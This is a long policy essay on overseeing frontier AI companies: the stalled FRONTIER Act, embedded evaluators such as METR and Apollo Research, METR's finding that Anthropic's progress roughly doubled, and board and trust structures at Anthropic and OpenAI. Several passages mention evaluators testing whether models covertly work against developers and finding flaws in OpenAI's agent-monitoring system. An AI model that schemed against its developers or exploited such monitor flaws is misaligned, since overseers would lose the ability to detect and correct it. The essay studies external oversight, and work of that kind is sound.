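The FRONTIER Act has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers starting in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, but the reported changes do not address who picks the verifier. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

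The rewrite could still make it easier for states to try another arrangement. The July bill would stop states from imposing new third-party auditing duties on developers (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), whereas Trahan's November outline would let more protective state laws stand. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told a panel on 1 December that lawmakers there are weighing compulsory audits and looking for a way to keep auditors honest when the companies they check hire and pay them. Under Trahan's version, a state like Utah might be free to assign the auditors itself.

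## What have evaluators working inside AI companies established?

While lawmakers debate who should choose an AI company's auditors, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun admitting outside evaluators they chose themselves. These embedded evaluators work inside the company, ideally with nearly the same access as its staff, so they can examine unreleased models and training records and question the people who produced them. By early December 2026, a pilot at OpenAI had produced several smaller findings, and evaluators at Anthropic had produced one major finding, though much of the evidence for it remains secret.

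### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed, among other measures, that the companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would also embed outside evaluators. He promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

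OpenAI soon published its own expectations of assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these comprised four areas to examine and seven principles, and included time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published. Such delays are normal in computer security because attackers can exploit a flaw that becomes public before it is fixed. The delays also let a company announce the problem and the solution together.

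On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, and that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. In principle, each layer can catch problems that the one below it misses. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an evaluator whom a company shuts out can do little except complain in public.

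The accord also seems to require less than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges that OpenAI's later arrangements plausibly satisfy the accord but not Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI cited only the accord when it announced them.

### What the contracts allow

Outside testers used to work under much tighter control. Contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required them to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI offered to pay them, but payment never depended on the results. As late as October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level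 access in AI safety push*.

Anthropic had become more flexible by 15 October, when it published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is on this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. Its only member so far is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and assesses the risks they pose.

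Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR again, and the research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments and rights differ a good deal.

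| Evaluator, team and time | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic: six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of internal risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI: six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Agreed models, data and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
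| METR at OpenAI: two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the systems that monitor models | Copies of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
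| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. Transluce takes none for its pilot with OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the other terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the individuals on the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will give an uncut report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it can't tell the public what it finds in a model that only OpenAI's staff use, however worrying the finding.

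Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

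A rule against publishing hearsay is reasonable. The rule about unapproved conversations is harder to defend, because an employee with something awkward to report must expect her employer to learn that she came forward. Apollo's terms could make OpenAI's staff as reluctant to volunteer information as Meta's researchers reportedly were in the 2020 election study.

Some of the new terms still improve on those of 2025. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limitations publicly an essential part of the agreement.

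Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that its researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, which includes debugging. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may give OpenAI excellent technical help, but helping a company train its models is not the same as checking its claims for the public.

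### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI staff's messages on Slack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but this criticism is based on a footnote in OpenAI's own announcement.

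OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. OpenAI does have a security problem, because METR also works inside Anthropic, a direct competitor, and a careless evaluator could carry valuable secrets between them. That risk is a good reason for secure laptops and background checks, but a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose whom the evaluators may interview. The term "employee-like" also has a fairly clear ordinary meaning, and Transluce states that its access does not meet it.

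In October, before these terms became public, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

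OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase, not a retreat. Boise State Public Radio's account doesn't give the company's reasons for the dismissals, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the researchers' views on evaluators played any part. Former employees may also judge a company harshly after losing their jobs. But the assessors' published terms support Korbak's complaint about access, regardless of why he left.

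### Two years of progress in one

On 5 November, METR published the most important result so far in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It had investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If the speedup becomes large enough, dangerous capabilities could appear faster than safeguards against them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, roughly half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The project began before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic counts it as separate from the embedded programme, but it relied on the same kind of inside access.

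The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models' scores rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

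The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This may be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

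The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the pace of progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported that AI made them about twelve times as productive on average, but this figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews. It is also hard to reconcile with only a doubling in the pace of progress, unless people overestimate their productivity or other parts of the work slow them down.

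METR also examined whether Anthropic had described the risks of this acceleration accurately. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The review also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it accepted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators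 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement made a borderline result sound clear, though it wasn't false. An auditor with only the public report could not have noticed this. The finding is modest, but this is the clearest case so far of an evaluator using inside access to test a company's public statement.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. It also included a table showing which important pieces of evidence it could discuss. But it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than ideal, especially because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

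The redactions covered some of what an outside expert would most want to examine. For example, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. An expert who suspects METR overlooked one therefore can't check its reasoning.

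Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers speed up, which would worsen the risk METR had described. The safety argument is plausible, but it conveniently supports the same redactions as the commercial one. No independent reviewer with security expertise decided which passages were dangerous.

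Anthropic had broader rights to redact this work by METR than it has under the terms it announced in October. It could remove any non-public information from the November reports, but the terms for the six-person team allow redactions only in narrowly defined categories. The team's first report will show how much difference the new wording makes, which may be very little if Anthropic can treat most facts about its research methods as "model architecture".

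The evidence from OpenAI is even more limited. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found several flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. Soni and Mehraj write in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose where it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The pilot probably made OpenAI safer, but it gave the public little basis for judging how safe the company was before or after it.

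### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Like embedded evaluators, these examiners spend months among the people they check and see documents that are not shared outside the company.

Embedded evaluators have much weaker legal powers than American bank examiners, who have a statutory right to inspect a bank's records and can question its officers under oath. If examiners find serious problems, their agency can order the bank to stop unsafe practices or fine it. Embedded evaluators have only a contract, and the company that chose them can decline to renew it. Anthropic can promise not to veto a finding, but no law obliges it to give METR access next year.

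AI evaluators also work in smaller teams than bank examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents. His firm sells security services, but METR's own experience supports him. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and had so much material to cover that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

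But legal powers did not make the bank examiners effective. In 2009, after the financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the Columbia University finance professor David Beim to review how the New York Fed supervised banks. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described supervisors as too deferential to the banks, which made them less forceful in looking for problems and following up on them. Staff were also reluctant to contradict their superiors. One supervisor told Beim he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

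METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, and its new team shares an office building with people Anthropic encourages to treat them as colleagues. Friendly relations help evaluators learn things, but can make them more reluctant to write a harsh conclusion. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

Public scrutiny gives embedded evaluators one advantage over bank examiners. American bank supervisors generally keep their ratings and reports confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell when an examiner has become too lenient. METR publishes its conclusions, and other researchers can dispute at least the parts that aren't redacted. Public criticism partly makes up for evaluators' lack of legal power, but it can't force a company to answer a question. A legislature could give evaluators both a legal right of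 entry and a duty to publish. Licensing verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, would not achieve this on its own if developers still chose which verifier to admit.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

METR depends on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Featured Research* says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units AI companies use to measure model usage. At Anthropic, METR used its free tokens mostly to analyse data.

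METR is therefore in a better position than an auditor who would lose a $2 million fee by writing an unwelcome report. But it can't do this kind of work without the companies' permission, and because it is known for its inside access, it has a good deal to lose if a company withdraws that access. METR has also disclosed social ties with people at the companies. Disclosure lets readers allow for these ties, but they can't tell how much a friendship affected a particular judgement. Because of this closeness, critics such as Bak-Coleman doubt that evaluators from the same circles can hold the industry to account.

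METR's record gives some reason for confidence. In May, METR (2026) argued publicly that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. An evaluator mainly concerned with keeping its access would probably have been gentler. METR's later reliance on informal Slack polls deserves similar scepticism, though the polls were only a small part of its evidence.

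The November finding is a weaker test of METR's independence because it was not clearly against Anthropic's interests. News that the company's models are improving twice as fast as before may alarm safety researchers but please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Both may be right, but outsiders can learn little from their agreement about what METR would do if it found something that threatened the share sale.

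The best reply to METR's critics is that no one without inside access, however independent, could have reached the November finding. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have argued that progress had continued at the same rate apart from one sudden jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores for the models Anthropic had kept for internal use are included.

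So inside access has produced knowledge that the public needed and would otherwise have lacked. It has not shown that an evaluator could catch a company determined to deceive her. METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. Findings also don't automatically trigger any action. When METR concluded that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, McCandlish responded by promising that the company would soon publish its own analysis and take new safety measures, which Anthropic itself will choose.

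### What the evaluators have not been asked

All these assignments concern risk. METR is examining whether Anthropic's models are dangerous and whether the company handles the danger honestly, while the assessors at OpenAI are studying deceptive models, monitoring and training. None of them is assigned to study who gains from the models, at what price, or who loses income because of them.

Some of the evidence that evaluators see inside AI companies would help show whether concentrated computing power serves the public. METR reviewed how Anthropic divided its training compute between different kinds of work. An evaluator with the same records could check a promise to reserve a tenth of the company's compute for medical research, though the records wouldn't show whether patients benefited. The evaluator could also measure how long the company keeps its most capable models to itself and which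 customers get them first. Both matter more if those models are helping the company pull ahead.

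## Can a trust or a charity hold a company to a public purpose?

A body that controls a company's board is harder for the company to remove than an outside evaluator, whose contract it can decline to renew. Anthropic has given a trust the power to choose most of its directors, and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Both companies have written a public purpose into their charters. These arrangements affect who makes decisions and what those people may consider, but they do much less to show outsiders whether the public benefits.

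### What Delaware law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may spend its money on other people only if this plausibly helps the stockholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

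The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets. Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion and help hospitals, but make cyberattacks easier. If the directors inform themselves and have no personal stake, they can meet their duty by either releasing the model or holding it back. A court would step in only if no person of sound judgement could have approved their decision.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's flotation therefore made a lawsuit far easier to bring, since 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation of its May 2026 funding round. But a translator who lost her job to AI, or a hospital that never received the compute it was promised, still can't sue under this duty without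 buying shares. Investors who own $2 million of stock will often want the company to give more weight to profit, and they can use the same provision to argue for that.

The law also requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and chooses how to measure progress. It doesn't have to publish the report or use an outside standard, so the report would fail several of the seven tests for a validator.

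A company can also give up its public benefit status. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company do so with the approval of its board and a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless its charter requires more. Elon Musk's xAI, incorporated in Nevada under a similar law, dropped the status in 2024, but this was not widely known until CNBC reported it the following year.

### Who chooses Anthropic's seven directors?

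Because the legal duty is so hard to enforce, it matters a lot who sits on the board. Anthropic addresses this with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust owns a single Class T share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no right to profits.

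The seven co-founders control another special share, Class F, through a company called Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore outvote every other stockholder. They can do this without owning much of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites a report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2%.

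The table compares the board as it stood in early October with the arrangements in the stock-market filing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reconstructs the October board from the company's charter.

| Seats | Who chose the directors before the flotation | Who chooses them afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The trust |
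| Two | Common stockholders: Dario and Daniela Amodei | All voting stockholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders |
| One | Investors with preferred stock: Yasmin Razavi | Apparently the same general vote |

The seventh seat has caused some confusion because a separate group of investors used to fill it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes only two routes onto the new board. The trust elects the Class T directors, and the founders' 50.1% counts in elections for all the others. If the board keeps seven seats, the founders can decide three of them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. Any condition on that seat could matter a lot, because the trust needs all four of its directors for a majority.

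Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three others, and under the charter the chief executive normally broke any tie. One empty seat therefore left the trust without the majority it was entitled to for about five months. The trust could have filled the seat at any time, so the delay is better evidence of how it works in practice than of its legal powers.

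The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with people who would.

### Who can overrule the trust?

The lawyers who described the trust in 2023 explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' agreement. They called this "a kind of failsafe", in a passage quoted in the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The worry is that investors could use the failsafe against trustees who were doing their job. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard law paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust altogether.

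Outsiders have had trouble judging how likely that is. Under the charter that loops examined, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. The power to dissolve the trust therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The flotation may have made the trust harder for outside investors to abolish but easier for the people it is supposed to restrain. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can now overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees vote on such special matters through Class E shares, which, he writes, they receive almost entirely in proportion to how much stock they have pledged to charity.

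Both special classes of share will eventually expire. The founders' 50.1% vote will end once most of them have left, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that. The board will then split into three groups serving overlapping three-year terms, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. This would slow a hostile takeover, since a buyer couldn't replace all the directors at one annual meeting. But these protections will begin only after the founders have made many of the most important decisions.

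### Protection from investors

Anthropic's founders have a serious reason for wanting to limit investors' control. If the company has a dangerous model ready in March and a rival will release a similar one in April, delaying release immediately costs stockholders money, while the benefit goes mostly to people who own no stock. Anthropic warns in its filing that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Directors would find it much harder to delay a release if they feared losing their seats at the next annual meeting.

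But investors sometimes notice a real problem and push a company towards the public interest, and protecting a founder from greedy stockholders also protects him from these investors. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. Stockholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

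Commercial pressure also comes from sources other than voting power. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that Anthropic has to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That includes $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, whether or not it uses the chips. Both companies hold shares without ordinary voting rights, so neither can vote out a cautious director, but bills of that size still give Anthropic a strong reason to keep selling.

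The trustees and founders are also not accountable to the public. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* stresses that the arrangements keep trustees financially disinterested, which is an advantage over an auditor who depends on the company's fees. But a trustee who displeases her colleagues can lose her seat within a year, so she lacks the security that Yoshino and Lemos want for overseers.

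Trustees can also take jobs at the company they oversee. In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he went easy on Anthropic as a trustee, but a waiting period before such moves would be a small burden.

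By late October the trustees were Stubbs, the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, the defence think-tank head Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks good for corporate governance but not for AI safety. It also doesn't look much like a cross-section of the people AI affects.

Anthropic's stockholders have less protection than usual. Because the trust elects most of the board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and can skip some normal requirements. It is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominations and corporate governance committee.

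### OpenAI, November 2023

Anthropic's trust has had no public test as severe as the one OpenAI's charity faced in 2023. The charity's board then controlled the company outright and had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. In principle, this was the kind of stop Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for, because identifiable people noticed something they thought was wrong and acted on it.

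The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman lasted less than a week. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff, many of whom held equity that could have lost much of its value in the crisis. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

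The charity had the legal power it needed, and no court overturned its decision. It lost because the company depended largely on employees who could leave and chips that Microsoft owned. A controlling body may have little practical control if it cannot keep the staff, the money or the hardware.

The episode is weaker evidence about other boards than it first appears, because the directors hardly explained their decision. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. A board that published strong evidence of a danger to the public might have kept more of the staff's support, though employees' shares would still have given them a reason to doubt it.

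During the crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. He may have been right that it would not happen in the same way. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei today, the founders and employees might not need to threaten to quit, because they may be able to overrule the trust under the company's rules.

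### The bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI reorganised its ownership in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, with a right to more if their value rises steeply over many years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

OpenAI needed two state officials not to object. In American law, an attorney general usually enforces a charity's purposes on behalf of the public, because the beneficiaries are too numerous and scattered to do it themselves. OpenAI's charity was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say over what happened to its assets. They set conditions that included the following:

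- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of that committee, must not sit on the company's board.
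- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The second condition goes further than ordinary public benefit law, which would let directors weigh a safety risk against profit. The third gives a named committee the power to say no. Unlike Anthropic's trust, this arrangement also gives the public an enforcer who doesn't need to own $2 million of stock.

The fourth condition is modest, because a Foundation board of eight could meet it with six members still on the company's board. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors served on both boards. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. If the company misled the public, most of the people responsible for replacing its directors would have to replace themselves. Shared directors bring knowledge of the business, but Kolter has the right to attend the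 company's board meetings as an observer, so a Foundation director can get most of that knowledge without a seat on the company's board.

The conditions may not be permanent either. One person interviewed by Fortune worried that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure kept it from getting a good price for its shares. Elections can also replace the attorneys general, and both states benefit from having large AI companies.

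### $167 billion in assets, $41 million in grants

The Foundation's other task is to spend money for the public's benefit. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion, and it made about $41 million in grants that year. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. That rule may not bind the OpenAI Foundation, but at that rate it would have paid out more than $8 billion, about 200 times the actual figure.

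The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Foundation, which received its shares only two months before the end of the year and has to sell them before it can spend the money. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the more the company succeeds, the more the charity will have to spend. OpenAI also announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks. But the commitment is hard to check because it has no yearly schedule, and the grants in 2025 came to less than 0.2% of the $25 billion.

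Taylor's argument also implies a conflict of interest. A 1% rise in the value of the Foundation's holdings would be worth about $1.7 billion, roughly forty times what it gave away in 2025. Its directors could believe that releasing a risky model is the charitable choice because the proceeds would fund hospitals. Anthropic's trustees don't face this temptation because their share gives them no right to profits.

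Anthropic has kept its philanthropy separate from its governance. In October 2026 it said it would put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, into a Public Benefit Fund. Kahn reports that the fund will give to philanthropic organisations and may directly support people AI has harmed, such as workers who lost their jobs to it. Mowshowitz notes that the shares will carry no vote while the fund holds them. The fund therefore can't restrain the company, but there will also be no reason to suspect it of staying quiet to protect its endowment.

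### Meta's court for posts

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but has no power over Meta's directors. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it decides whether to provide more when the money runs low.

Meta has to follow the Oversight Board's decisions on particular posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board's wider recommendations are only advice, though Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. By the Board's own count, Meta had carried out or made progress on about three quarters of the more than 300 recommendations the Board issued in its first five years. "Made progress" could mean a little work or a lot, and Meta can more easily accept a request to clarify a rule than one that would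 cost money. In 2023 the Board recommended suspending the accounts of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, for at least six months after he threatened his opponents in a video. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but did not suspend him.

The Board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra layers of review. A larger limit is that the Board can order Meta to restore a photograph but not to change how it makes money or where it puts its data centres. In January 2025 Meta ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board had no power to stop these changes, though it later criticised Meta for announcing them hastily.

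Even so, the Board publishes reasoned findings about specific things Meta has done, so outsiders can see when Meta has ignored the Board. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's Foundation routinely publishes such findings.

### What Denmark's foundations show

Control by a charity has a much longer record in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Foundations also held on to their companies longer than other kinds of owner did.

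These results counter the common objection that a company without profit-seeking owners in charge will soon fail. They don't establish how much of the stability comes from the foundations, because a founder is more likely to hand a healthy company to a foundation than a struggling one, and some of these companies would probably have lasted anyway. They also don't show that the companies serve the public, since a company can stay solvent, plan for the long term and last a century without doing much public good.

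*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), an earlier study by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, bears more directly on OpenAI. It examined how separate Danish foundations were from the companies they owned, for example in whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies with greater separation tended to be more profitable, though the study did not show that the separation was the cause. If some distance does help a foundation judge whether a company is making money, it presumably helps at least as much in judging whether the company is keeping a promise to the public, which is harder.

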